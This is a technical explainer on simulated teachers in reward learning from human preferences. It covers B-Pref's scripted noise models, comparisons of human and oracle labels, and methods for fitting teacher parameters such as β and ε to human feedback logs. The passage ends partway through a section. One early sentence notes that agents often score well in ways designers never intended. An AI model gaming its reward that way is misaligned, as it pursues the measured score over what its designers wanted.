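# Simulated teachers fitted to human feedback data in reward learning

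## What is a simulated teacher, and how do the standard ones work?

A simulated teacher is a program that stands in for a person when researchers test algorithms that learn from human feedback. These algorithms are part of reward learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what someone wants from their comparisons, corrections, ratings or demonstrations, because nobody has managed to write the goal as a formula. Most simulated teachers are scripted. A designer gives the program a known reward function and rules for answering questions about it, and the rules may include deliberate errors. The alternative is a fitted teacher, whose behaviour researchers estimate from real people's recorded answers. Nobody has settled whether fitted teachers can replace scripted ones, and the answer matters to anyone who chooses an algorithm because it performed best in a simulated test.

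### Learning from comparisons

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, by trial and error. At each step the environment returns a number, the reward, and the agent learns to maximize the total. Somebody has to write the function that computes the reward, which is difficult for tasks like cooking or driving. Agents often score well in ways the designer never intended.

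Preference-based reinforcement learning puts a teacher's judgments in place of the written reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the loop that later work has mostly kept:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, and leaves a record of its behaviour.
2. The algorithm takes two segments (short clips) from that record and shows them to a teacher, who prefers one, calls them equal, or declares them impossible to compare. In the last case the algorithm discards the question.
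3. The algorithm adjusts a neural network, the reward model, so that the rewards it predicts account for the answers collected so far.
4. The policy trains on the predicted rewards as if the environment had supplied them, and new behaviour comes up for comparison.

Their clips lasted one to two seconds. They trained several reward models at once and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

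Step 3 needs a formula that connects rewards to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the return of segment A, meaning the sum of its rewards. The probability that the teacher prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

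Only the difference between the two returns affects the teacher's choice. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the reward gap between two segments affects the teacher's answer. At β = 0, the teacher picks either segment with equal probability. With a gap of 1, it picks the better segment 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5, and the errors vanish as β grows without limit. A scripted teacher that follows this rule is called Boltzmann-rational, and its error-free limit is called the oracle teacher. Because β multiplies the gap, its effect depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward in a task by ten without changing β makes the teacher far more reliable.

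### Why benchmarks do without people

Christiano and colleagues paid contractors, who took three to five seconds for an average comparison, and one experiment required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. That is manageable for a single experiment, but a benchmark has to collect answers for every algorithm, task and setting, and repeat each run several times to average out chance. B-Pref, the benchmark described below, allows up to 20,000 questions per training run on some tasks and uses ten runs per result. At the contractors' pace, ten such runs would take roughly 170 to 280 hours of uninterrupted work for one algorithm on one task.

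Besides spending time and money, an experimenter who trains an agent on human answers can't measure exactly how well the agent does what the person wanted. Nobody can look up the reward function in a person's head. With a scripted teacher, the experimenter knows the reward function, called the ground-truth reward, hides it from the learning algorithm, and later uses it to score the agent. The teacher's answers are also immediate and free, and other laboratories can reproduce them. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, give scale and reproducibility as their reasons for simulating six kinds of feedback, from ratings to corrections, instead of collecting feedback from people.

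The simplest scripted teacher is the oracle. Christiano and colleagues ran one alongside their contractors, and many researchers still use only an oracle. According to *SPEAR* (October 2026), a paper on robot manipulation, many existing systems and benchmarks assume an idealized scripted teacher with privileged access to the true reward.

### SimTeacher, line by line

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) objected that real people are not perfectly rational, so in *B-Pref* they built a benchmark around simulated teachers that make mistakes. Its central algorithm, SimTeacher, takes two segments and the ground-truth reward as input. It has five adjustable parameters: β, a discount factor γ, a mistake probability ε, and two thresholds. It performs the following steps in order.

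The **Skip** teacher gives no answer when both segments have returns below the threshold δ_skip. It imitates a person who would rather discard the question when neither clip shows anything desirable.

The **Equal** teacher labels two segments a tie if their returns differ by less than δ_equal. A tie gives each segment a label of 0.5 in the training data.

**Choose.** Otherwise the teacher picks a preference at random, with probabilities from a modified Bradley-Terry formula that multiplies the reward at step t of an H-step segment by γ^(H−t). The last step counts in full and earlier steps count for less, which models myopia, here the habit of judging a clip by its ending.

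**Mistake.** With probability ε the teacher then reverses its answer, however obvious the right one was.

The choice and mistake steps both produce wrong labels. Errors from the choice formula are most common when the two segments are almost equally good, and rare when one is much better. Errors from the mistake step are just as likely on easy questions as on hard ones.

Lee and colleagues derive six teachers from this algorithm by starting from the oracle and changing one thing at a time to isolate the effect of each flaw. To see how much the six can differ, suppose segment A has rewards (5, 0, 0) and segment B has rewards (0, 0, 4.5). A gets its reward at the start, while B gets a slightly smaller one at the end.

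| Teacher | Settings | Answer for A against B |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | A, always |
| Stoc | as Oracle, but β = 1 | A with probability 0.62 |
| Mistake | as Oracle, but ε = 0.1 | A with probability 0.90 |
| Skip | as Oracle, but δ_skip > 0 | A, unless the threshold lies above 5 |
| Equal | as Oracle, but δ_equal > 0 | A, or a tie once the threshold passes 0.5 |
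| Myopic | as Oracle, but γ = 0.9 | B, always |

The oracle compares 5 with 4.5 and picks A. Stoc uses the same gap of 0.5 but picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.62, so it is wrong more than a third of the time. The myopic teacher shrinks A's reward twice, to 5 × 0.9² = 4.05, and leaves B's at 4.5, so it picks B every time. Repeating the question would not reveal the error. A teacher with both γ = 0.9 and β = 1 would choose A 39% of the time.

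Skip and Equal also need a rule for setting their thresholds, because reward scales differ between tasks. Lee and colleagues set each threshold to a tenth of the average total reward the current policy earns over the length of a segment, so the threshold rises as the agent improves. If the agent in the example earns an average of 4 over three steps, the threshold is 0.4 and the Equal teacher prefers A. Once the agent earns 6, the threshold is 0.6 and the teacher labels the same two clips a tie.

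The discount factor γ also has a scale problem, because its effect depends on segment length, and B-Pref does not correct for this. On its walking tasks a segment has 50 steps, and with γ = 0.9 the last ten carry about 65% of the total weight, while the first step has roughly half a percent of the last step's weight. On the robot-arm tasks segments have 25 steps, and the last ten carry about 70%. This weighting may not reflect how people watch clips. The designers chose round numbers for the values 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and B-Pref reports no human data to support them.

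### What B-Pref measured

The benchmark has four tasks. Two ask a simulated body with two or four legs to walk, and two ask a robot arm to press a button or to sweep an object into a hole. Its main score is the normalized return:

$$\text{normalized return} = \frac{\text{average return of the agent trained on preferences}}{\text{average return of an agent trained on the ground-truth reward}}$$

A score of 1 means that learning from comparisons did as well as learning from the true reward function. On the robot-arm tasks, the researchers measured the success rate instead. They report the interquartile mean over ten runs, which leaves out the best and worst quarters. The ratio can exceed 1. Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained on human answers did better on some tasks than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because people's judgments made the reward easier to learn from.

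Lee and colleagues compared two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is their version of the 2017 method with a newer training procedure. PEBBLE adds a phase in which the agent explores without any reward, so that the first clips it shows the teacher are varied. It also reuses old experience, which it relabels each time the reward model changes. PEBBLE performed better in most environments, with large gains on the robot-arm tasks.

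Both algorithms performed fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, the teachers whose labels are never wrong, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Label smoothing, a common remedy that trains the reward model to treat each label as slightly uncertain, brought only marginal gains for PEBBLE with the Mistake teacher on the two-legged walker. Surprisingly, ties and skipped questions helped the agent more than a full set of perfect labels did on the four-legged walker, a hard task.

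All of these results come from scripted teachers rather than people. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each teacher on its own "may not exactly model real human behavior" and suggest that users of the benchmark combine several flaws. They also used their teachers to give design advice. On the four-legged walker, for example, PEBBLE learned more when it queried the pairs on which its reward model was least certain than when it drew pairs at random. A researcher who follows that advice with human teachers assumes that people make errors on roughly the same pairs as the scripted teachers. There is some reason to doubt this, because the pairs a model is uncertain about may well be hard for people too.

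### Hand-set noise in 2026

Five years after B-Pref, researchers still take their noise from it. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (July 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues sort simulated users into groups with similar tastes and train one robot policy per group. The simulated users label single clips "good" or "bad", so the researchers adapted the five B-Pref flaws to that format. They apply one randomly chosen flaw to each label, at either a mild setting that alters 16% of the labels or a stronger one that alters 28%. They say earlier work often did this to make studies with scripted labellers more credible, and they leave tests with real people for later.

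A month later, *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) applied all five flaws to every question, with γ = 0.9, β = 12, a 10% chance of reversal, and both thresholds at a tenth of the user's mean segment return. The two papers share authors at Yonsei University in Seoul, so they aren't independent evidence of what the field does. The July paper's remark about earlier work is better evidence that the practice is common.

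The two papers both use the B-Pref name for their rules, but they show that a value of β means little by itself. In the July paper, a clip's score lies between 0 and 1 and the cut-off for "good" is 0.5. With β = 1, the stochastic rule calls even a perfect clip "good" with a probability of only 0.62. In the August paper, β = 12 multiplies sums over 25 steps, and when two sums differ by 0.5, the teacher picks the higher one 99.8% of the time, before any reversal.

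The settings can also change the algorithms' ranking, so a measure of ranking agreement is needed. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on the algorithms' ranks instead of their scores. Kendall's τ is the share of algorithm pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. Both measures run from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

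Kim and Choi tested six methods on a simulated running robot whose twelve users cared about speed and energy use. Their own method ranked first with both the oracle and the noisy teacher. A baseline with an added exploration bonus fell from second with the oracle (satisfaction score 0.239) to fourth with the noisy teacher (0.168), while the same baseline without the bonus rose from third to second. The last two methods also changed places, but their oracle scores were too close for that to mean much. The rank correlations between the two orderings, calculated from the published scores, are τ = 0.60 and ρ = 0.77. These figures are rough because each score comes from three runs, and they compare one scripted teacher with another. They do show that a benchmark's ranking can depend on the hand-set parameters of the simulated teacher.

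Some 2026 papers also collect answers from people, usually only a few. *LEMUR* (July 2026) relies on scripted teachers but adds a check in which two of its authors each answered 200 questions in under half an hour. It presents this as proof that the method can work with human answers, not as a measurement of ordinary users. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses human labels on seven datasets, with some labels from four participants outside robotics. Its method averaged 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with scripted ones. This small drop is reassuring about that method, but ranking it against others would require the same comparison for them.

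### What makes a teacher fitted

A fitted teacher is a simulated teacher whose parameters, or entire model, researchers estimate from records of real human feedback. The simplest approach keeps SimTeacher's structure and the ground-truth reward, but replaces the hand-set β, γ and ε with the values that best match a log of human answers. A more ambitious approach drops that structure and trains a neural network to predict what people choose. Both kinds are still programs, so they keep the speed and repeatability of scripted teachers. Metz and colleagues, who generate simulated feedback from a reward with added noise, call for studies with human subjects to find appropriate noise values. There is evidence that simulated and human feedback differ. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), for example, people often gave different ratings to behaviour with similar returns,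 while the simulated teacher did not.

The teacher model and the learner's reward model are easy to confuse because both usually use the same Bradley-Terry formula. The teacher model uses it to produce labels from a known reward function. The reward model is part of the learning algorithm, which receives only the labels and uses the formula to estimate the rewards behind them. In B-Pref, the learner has no information about which flaw its teacher has. It always assumes a plain Bradley-Terry teacher, which is wrong for the myopic teacher.

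An often-cited 10% error rate shows how a learner's assumptions about human error get confused with the errors of a simulated teacher. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people slip at a constant rate even on easy questions. Metz and colleagues describe this as a simulated teacher whose labels switch 10% of the time. In the original paper, the assumption is part of the learner's reward model, where it weakens the conclusions drawn from each answer, and the synthetic oracle makes no errors. The error rates also differ, since someone who answers one question in ten at random is wrong on about 5% of easy questions, while B-Pref's Mistake teacher is wrong on 10%.

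Language-model research already uses large teachers fitted to human feedback. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), the simulated person is a large network built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Given a prompt and two responses, it computes a reward for each, converts the two rewards into a choice probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and draws a choice at random. The policies that learn from these choices use a much smaller model, with 9 billion parameters. The teacher is deliberately larger so that its choices are more complex than anything the learner can represent, as human choices presumably are. The paper argues that this makes its results more likely to carry over to people. The fitted network also serves as the ground-truth reward, so any error in the fit affects both the labels and the target, whereas a robot benchmark can check its agent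 against a reward function that is separate from the teacher.

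## How do real people's labels differ from a scripted teacher's?

Researchers can test whether scripted labels are a fair substitute for human ones by training the same algorithm on each and comparing the agents. Agents usually learn somewhat less from human labels than from the same number of oracle labels, but on some tasks they learn more, and in one large comparison using human labels changed which algorithm performed best. The difference arises partly because people make mistakes and partly because they judge behaviour by a different standard from the reward function.

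### The 2017 comparison

Christiano and colleagues compared people with an oracle teacher on eight simulated robot tasks. For each task, they trained the algorithm on 700 human answers and, separately, on 350, 700 or 1,400 oracle answers. Human answers were between half as efficient as the oracle's and equally efficient, depending on the task. On seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human answers per game often did about as well as agents trained on 3,300 oracle answers.

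The results were reversed on two tasks. On Ant, a simulated robot with several legs, human labels did significantly better than oracle labels. The written instructions told contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright and to use speed only to break ties, which turned out to be a good way to teach walking. The reward function also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns any reward. People gave credit for getting closer to the car ahead, and the agent trained on their labels beat one trained on the game's own score.

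The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level of Qbert, a game about changing the colour of blocks. Christiano and colleagues suspect that clips of one or two seconds were too confusing to judge.

These results are weaker than they look on a chart. Each human curve comes from a single run, while the oracle curves average three or five runs. An author, rather than a contractor, labelled two of the eight robot tasks. The researchers also removed the penalties for large motor forces from the reward functions, because people can't see those forces in a video. This brought the oracle closer to what people can judge, so a benchmark that keeps such penalties would probably show a wider gap between human and oracle results.

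Christiano and colleagues list labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors, and the uneven pace at which contractors worked as possible reasons for the shortfall on Atari. When someone answers many questions in one sitting, the labels are concentrated on whatever the agent was doing at the time. This concentration can hurt training even if every answer is correct, and a scripted teacher that answers every question immediately cannot reproduce it.

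### Fifty people per question

The most detailed comparison comes from Apple. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. For each task, they trained one agent on human labels, one on oracle labels and one on the ground-truth reward, which served as an upper bound. The learning method was close to PEBBLE, with an extra training signal that taught the reward model how the walker moves.

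All agents shared their first 10,000 steps, in which they explored without any information about the task. The researchers then collected labels in ten rounds, 20,000 steps apart. In each round, the algorithm chose 200 pairs of clips on which its reward models disagreed most, and fifty people judged each pair. They could pick either clip, call the two equal, or say that they could not tell. The majority answer became the label, and the researchers discarded pairs on which the majority could not tell, at most 27 in any round. For each of ten runs, they trained the reward model on a separate random draw of 100 of the remaining pairs. After the last round, at step 190,000, the agents trained to step 500,000 without new labels. In all, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers, an average of 138 each.

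The score is again the normalized return, but it compares the two agents at the same point in training. A score of 1 therefore means that the agent performed as well as the other after the same amount of training, which is little evidence of whether it had mastered the task.

| Period | Stand: human / oracle | Walk: human / oracle | Run: human / oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
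| Average, steps 0 to 190,000 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| Average, steps 190,000 to 500,000 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

The first round is the cleanest comparison because both teachers judged the same pairs. From the second round on, each agent produced its own clips, so the pairs differed. People did better than the oracle on all three tasks in the first round. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties. The early clips show a walker flailing, and people often called two such clips equal, while the oracle always preferred the one with the slightly higher return. This fits B-Pref's result that its Equal teacher helped the agent more than perfect labels did on the four-legged walker.

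Human labels gave better results only briefly, early on. Averaged over the whole labelling period, they performed almost identically to the scripted teacher's labels, and after that the scripted teacher's labels did better. The gap is widest for standing, the easiest of the three tasks, where the agent trained on human labels stayed at about 0.6 while the other nearly matched the upper bound. Metcalf and colleagues think people could no longer steer the agent once its behaviour came close to the target.

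In the first round, the majority label matched the oracle's 71% of the time for standing, 75% for walking and only 58% for running, yet running had the smallest difference in performance. Agreement between labels is a poor guide to how well the trained agents will do. The figures overstate human error because the oracle never declared a tie on these pairs, so every human tie counted as a mismatch.

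Agreement among the people is just as hard to interpret. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, even as the people's labels fell behind the oracle's. After one round of feedback, training on the 100 pairs with the most agreement gave worse results than training on 100 random pairs for standing (0.55 vs. 0.66) and walking (0.56 vs. 0.87), and slightly better results for running (1.08 vs. 1.01). The 100 pairs with the least agreement gave the worst results on every task.

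A majority vote of fifty people is much more accurate than one person's label. If each person independently picks the better of two clips 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. Voting removes most random slips but keeps the errors people share, so the results for a single user could be considerably worse. The study also compared people only with the oracle, so it can't show whether a scripted teacher with errors would have matched them more closely. Because it tested only one learning method, it also can't show whether methods would rank the same with human labels as with the oracle's.

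### Human error or a different goal?

The ground-truth reward was used to produce both these scores and the oracle's labels, while people saw only a written description of the task. When an agent trained on people's labels scores lower, the people may have made mistakes or wanted something slightly different. For example, Metcalf and colleagues found that the agent people had taught to walk was running, with both feet off the ground at once.

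In other cases people noticed something that the reward function left out. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) looked at pairs on which people and an oracle disagreed. In one pair from AntMaze, a task in which a simulated ant must find its way through a maze, the oracle preferred the clip where the ant was closer to the goal. The person preferred the other clip because the ant nearer the goal had flipped over and was going nowhere. In another pair the person considered which way the ant was heading and the oracle did not. On a walking task the oracle ignored a fall. Kim and colleagues report high disagreement rates on all their tasks and warn that results from scripted teachers can mislead.

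The labellers were the authors themselves, who had also written the labelling instructions. The instructions were to mark down an ant that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was nearer the goal. The instructions therefore produced part of the disagreement, as they did for Ant in 2017. A designer could write the same rule into a scripted teacher by adding a penalty for flipping over. The examples show that the benchmark's reward function leaves out some of what people want, which is a separate problem from an unrealistic model of human error. This also affects fitted teachers, because a teacher model that keeps the benchmark's reward function and fits only an error rate would count the answers about the flipped ant as mistakes.

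People's judgments can also produce better agents by the benchmark's own measure. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected labels from about 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. On three simulated driving tasks, agents trained on these labels succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 63% for agents trained on scripted labels and 70% for agents trained on a reward the researchers had carefully assembled from eight factors. Most of the advantage over scripted labels came from a left turn across traffic, where the success rate was 70% with the crowd's labels and 52% with scripted ones.

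The crowd's labels also led to higher scores than the scripted teacher's on all five Atari games, although on three games the margin was too small to mean much with three runs each. One of the clear wins was Qbert, where human labels had failed in 2017. The average score there was about 11,300 with the crowd's labels and 8,200 with the scripted teacher's. The two Qbert experiments differ in many ways, including that the agent in the later one learned from recorded play and did not have to get past the first level on its own.

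### Does the kind of label change which algorithm wins?

A benchmark can remain useful when scores drop, as long as they drop by about the same amount for all algorithms. Testing only one method with both human and scripted labels is not enough to tell whether they do.

Evidence about how algorithms rank must come from studies that ran several of them on both human and scripted labels. Kim and colleagues, An and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues all did this offline, where the agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour instead of by trial and error. Their scripted teacher was again the oracle.

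Kim and colleagues compared three reward models. The plain one bases each moment's reward on that moment alone. The recurrent one also uses what happened earlier in the clip. The transformer does the same and learns how much weight to give each moment. The table shows average scores over four datasets for each group of tasks.

| Tasks | Labels | Plain | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
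| AntMaze | Oracle | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| AntMaze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | Oracle | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Walking and hopping | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Oracle | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The three models rank in the same order under both teachers for AntMaze and the robot arm. For walking and hopping, the recurrent model ranks first with oracle labels, but the transformer ranks first with human labels (Kendall's τ = 0.33). This reversal comes from one dataset, hopper-medium-expert, where scores varied enormously from run to run. Without that dataset, the three models rank in the same order under both teachers, with the transformer first.

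Switching from oracle to human labels changed the size of the gaps between models more than it changed their ranking. On walking and hopping, the transformer beat the plain model by half a point with oracle labels and by 21 points with human labels. A researcher who tested only with oracle labels would have concluded that the transformer was not worth its added complexity.

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, tested DPPO, a method that trains the policy to resemble the preferred clips and differ from the others, without using a reward model. They compared it with Kim and colleagues' transformer paired with each of two offline learning algorithms, IQL and CQL. With human labels on the walking and hopping tasks, DPPO averaged 78.8, the IQL version 67.8 and the CQL version 62.2. With scripted labels, DPPO and the IQL version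 scored about the same as before, while the CQL version scored much lower. An and colleagues conclude that human and scripted preferences "should not be treated interchangeably". The scores support this, but the three methods ranked in the same order with both kinds of label.

The same paper gives a reason to be careful with AntMaze results. The benchmark's official code sends the ant to the same goal in every episode, although the recorded data are based on a changing goal. When An and colleagues corrected this, IQL's score on one of the medium mazes fell from 62.0 to 1.5, even with the true reward. Kim and colleagues report AntMaze scores from this benchmark, as do Yuan and colleagues. If they used the official code, the fault affected both kinds of label, but the scores are weak evidence of how well an agent can navigate.

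The largest test of rankings is in Uni-RLHF. Yuan and colleagues combined two reward models, a plain one and a transformer, with three offline learning algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC). The next table shows each combination's average over nine datasets of walking, hopping and running robots, with its rank in brackets.

| Combination | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|
| TD3BC, plain | 74.8 (1) | 51.9 (5) |
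| IQL, plain | 73.7 (2) | 73.3 (1) |
| IQL, transformer | 69.9 (3) | 69.1 (3) |
| TD3BC, transformer | 63.3 (4) | 71.8 (2) |
| CQL, transformer | 52.1 (5) | 55.7 (4) |
| CQL, plain | 50.9 (6) | 50.1 (6) |

Here, the combination that ranks first with scripted labels ranks fifth with crowd labels. The rank correlations between the two rankings, calculated from these averages, are τ = 0.33 and ρ = 0.37. Someone who chose the scripted winner and trained it on crowd labels would score 21 points less than with the best alternative.

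With only three runs per dataset, some of this is chance, but the plain reward model's score with TD3BC fell on all nine datasets, which is too consistent to dismiss. On one dataset it fell from 86.0 to 26.3. The crowd's labels can't be the only cause, because IQL's scores with the same reward model hardly changed. Some feature of the rewards learned from human labels seems to harm TD3BC but has little effect on IQL. Yuan and colleagues suggest that transformers do well with human labels because they pick out key events as people do, but did not test this explanation separately.

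The rankings changed less on the other tasks. The same calculation gives τ = 0.73 for AntMaze and τ = 0.87 for a simulated robot hand. On both tasks, the only combinations that swapped places were adjacent pairs that used the same learning algorithm.

### Good enough for development, or misleading?

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using scripted labels to develop methods and to test which components of a method matter. A modest version of this claim has good support. In their experiment, the two kinds of label led to nearly the same performance as long as new labels kept coming. In 2017, an algorithm that learned from an oracle generally learned from people too, though more slowly. The methods also ranked in the same order with both kinds of label in An and colleagues' study and in two of Kim and colleagues' three groups of tasks. An oracle needs no human labelers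 and is usually a reliable first test of whether a new idea works at all.

Choosing between methods is more demanding, and the warning from Kim and colleagues matters more here. Their evidence that the order of methods changes is weak because it depends on one erratic dataset. The evidence from Yuan and colleagues is stronger, and it shows that even a wide lead with scripted labels can reverse with crowd labels. TD3BC with the plain reward model led CQL with the transformer by almost 23 points with scripted labels, but trailed it by nearly 4 with crowd labels.

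Metcalf and colleagues are more cautious about substituting the oracle for people at the end of training, where its results no longer carried over to them. This matters because benchmarks usually compare fully trained agents.

Neither side has shown that using the wrong model of human error causes the problem. Even without human labels, a scripted teacher that made mistakes might have revealed the weakness of TD3BC with the plain reward model. The scripted labels in Yuan and colleagues' main comparison are all error-free, so we can't tell from it whether B-Pref's hand-set noise would have been enough or whether a teacher needs to be fitted to people.

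### The public records of human labels

Fitting a simulated teacher requires records of real people's answers, and several of these studies collected them. Kim and colleagues gathered between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per dataset for mazes, walking robots and robot arms, and promised to publish them. Most sets took no more than ten minutes to label. An and colleagues reused the sets for hopping, walking and a robot hand, and labelled new ones for a running robot and a kitchen robot themselves. Uni-RLHF is by far the largest collection, with 30 datasets covering about 15 million steps of behaviour. Its Atari part has 2,000 comparisons for each of five games.

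These records are an imperfect sample of human behaviour. Authors labelled the smaller sets themselves, knowing the robots and the purpose of the experiment, and Kim and colleagues chose experts deliberately to get clean labels. Yuan and colleagues used ordinary crowd workers but showed them five worked examples, checked their answers against a small set labelled by experts, and threw out labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. In a trial on the left-turn driving task, this raised agreement with the experts to 98%. Such filtering is good practice when training an agent, but it is a problem when fitting a simulated teacher because it removes many of the errors the model is supposed to learn.

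Kim and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both describe an entry as two clips and a label. This is enough to estimate how often people's labels depart from the ground-truth reward. To measure inconsistency or drift, a researcher would also need to know who gave each label and when, and would need some pairs of clips that the same person labeled twice.

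## How is a teacher model fitted to logs of human feedback?

To fit a teacher model, a researcher searches for the parameter values under which the recorded human answers are most probable. The parameters may be a single number, β, or all the weights of a neural network. A more flexible model can reproduce more of people's behavior, but it needs more data. A benchmark that uses a network to predict feedback directly also lacks a ground-truth reward for scoring its agents.

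### Fitting β alone

The least flexible approach keeps the benchmark's reward function and estimates only β. For each pair of clips in the log, the researcher needs the two returns and the person's choice. Write Δ for the return of the better clip minus the return of the worse one, and let y be 1 if the person picked the better clip and 0 if not. The log-likelihood of the whole log is

$$\ell(\beta)=\sum_n \Big[\,y_n\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta_n)+(1-y_n)\ln\big(1-\sigma(\beta\Delta_n)\big)\Big],\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

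The maximum-likelihood estimate is the β that makes this sum largest. The sum normally has a single peak, which a computer finds almost instantly. If the person never picks the worse clip, the sum keeps rising as β increases, so the estimate grows without limit and the fitted teacher becomes the oracle.

When all pairs have the same return gap, β can be calculated directly. Suppose people pick the better segment in 80% of pairs with a gap of 1. The odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1, so the formula gives β = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. With 100 such answers the standard error of β is about 0.25, so a few hundred comparisons are enough for a usable estimate. Pairs with very small or very large gaps add little information about β, because a Boltzmann-rational teacher guesses on the small ones and almost never gets the large ones wrong. The most informative pairs are those that the person gets right about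 92% of the time.

The single number β also determines how the teacher behaves on every pair missing from the log. With β = 1.39, the teacher picks the better clip 99.6% of the time at a gap of 4. People make mistakes on easy comparisons too, and no value of β can represent someone who makes them at a constant rate.

### Fitting the rest of SimTeacher

Suppose the log also contains pairs with a gap of 4, and people got only 90% of them right. SimTeacher has a parameter for this, the mistake probability ε. Its answer is correct if it chooses the better clip and does not reverse the choice, or if it chooses the worse clip and does. Adding the two cases gives

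$$P(\text{better})=(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

At a large gap, σ is close to 1 and the formula approaches 1 − ε, so the 90% suggests ε = 0.1. At a gap of 1, we then need 0.1 + 0.8σ(β) = 0.8, which gives σ(β) = 0.875 and β = ln 7 ≈ 1.95. The table compares this fit with two that use β alone. The third row assumes the same number of pairs at each gap.

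| | β | ε | Correct at gap 1 | Correct at gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human log | | | 80% | 90% |
| β fitted to gap 1 only | 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 99.6% |
| β fitted to both gaps | 0.67 | 0 | 66% | 93% |
| β and ε fitted to both gaps | 1.95 | 0.1 | 80% | 90% |

A teacher with β as its only parameter, fitted to both gaps at once, matches the observed percentage at neither. A single β can account for the slips on easy pairs only by making the teacher much worse on hard ones. If the log holds 100 answers at each gap, they are about 270 times more probable under the two-parameter teacher. But two parameters can easily match two percentages, so a proper test of the formula needs pairs at other gaps.

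The log has to include easy questions to separate β from the mistake rate. If every pair had a reward gap of 1 and the teacher chose the better option 80% of the time, the data would fit β = 1.39 with no mistakes, β = 1.95 with 10% mistakes, or a perfectly rational teacher with 20% mistakes. Many logs come from algorithms that select pairs on which their reward models disagree, so they may contain few easy pairs. Even an ideal log cannot show why people make mistakes, because a teacher that reverses 10% of its answers produces the same mix of labels as one that answers 20% of questions at random.

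To fit the discount factor γ, the researcher replaces each return with SimTeacher's discounted sum and maximizes the likelihood over β, γ and ε together. This requires the reward at every step, not just the total, and pairs of clips whose high rewards come at different times. If every clip has a steady reward, γ only shrinks the gap between the sums, and a larger β compensates. In a steady clip of 50 steps, lowering γ from 1 to 0.9 cuts the sum to about a fifth, and multiplying β by about five restores the same choice probabilities. A later section discusses whether people judge clips by anything like a return.

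The thresholds for ties and skipped questions are harder to fit because Lee and colleagues made them hard cut-offs. If a log contains even one human tie above the tie threshold, or one clear preference below it, the whole log has probability zero under the model. People's ties don't follow such a sharp cut-off. A researcher can replace it with a smooth curve on which ties become gradually less common as the gap grows, but the resulting teacher is no longer quite SimTeacher.

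All these parameters may also vary between people and situations. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes a tool for collecting several kinds of human feedback, lists the task, the type of feedback, the stage of training and the user as factors that may affect β. Pooling everyone's answers hides such differences. If half the answers in a log come from people who are always right and half from people who click at random, 75% of the answers are correct however large the gap between the two options. The best fit is then a perfectly rational teacher with ε = 0.25, which describes neither kind of person. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that no single Boltzmann-rational teacher can represent a mixture of several with different values of β. Fitting each person separately avoids this problem if the log records who gave each answer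 and contains enough answers per person.

### Why choices cannot separate β from the reward scale

So far the return gaps have come from a reward function that the researcher already had. Without one, the log does not determine β, however many comparisons it contains. In the choice formula, β appears only multiplied by the gap, so a person with β = 1.39 who sees a gap of 1 chooses with the same probabilities as a person with β = 0.139 who sees a gap of 10.

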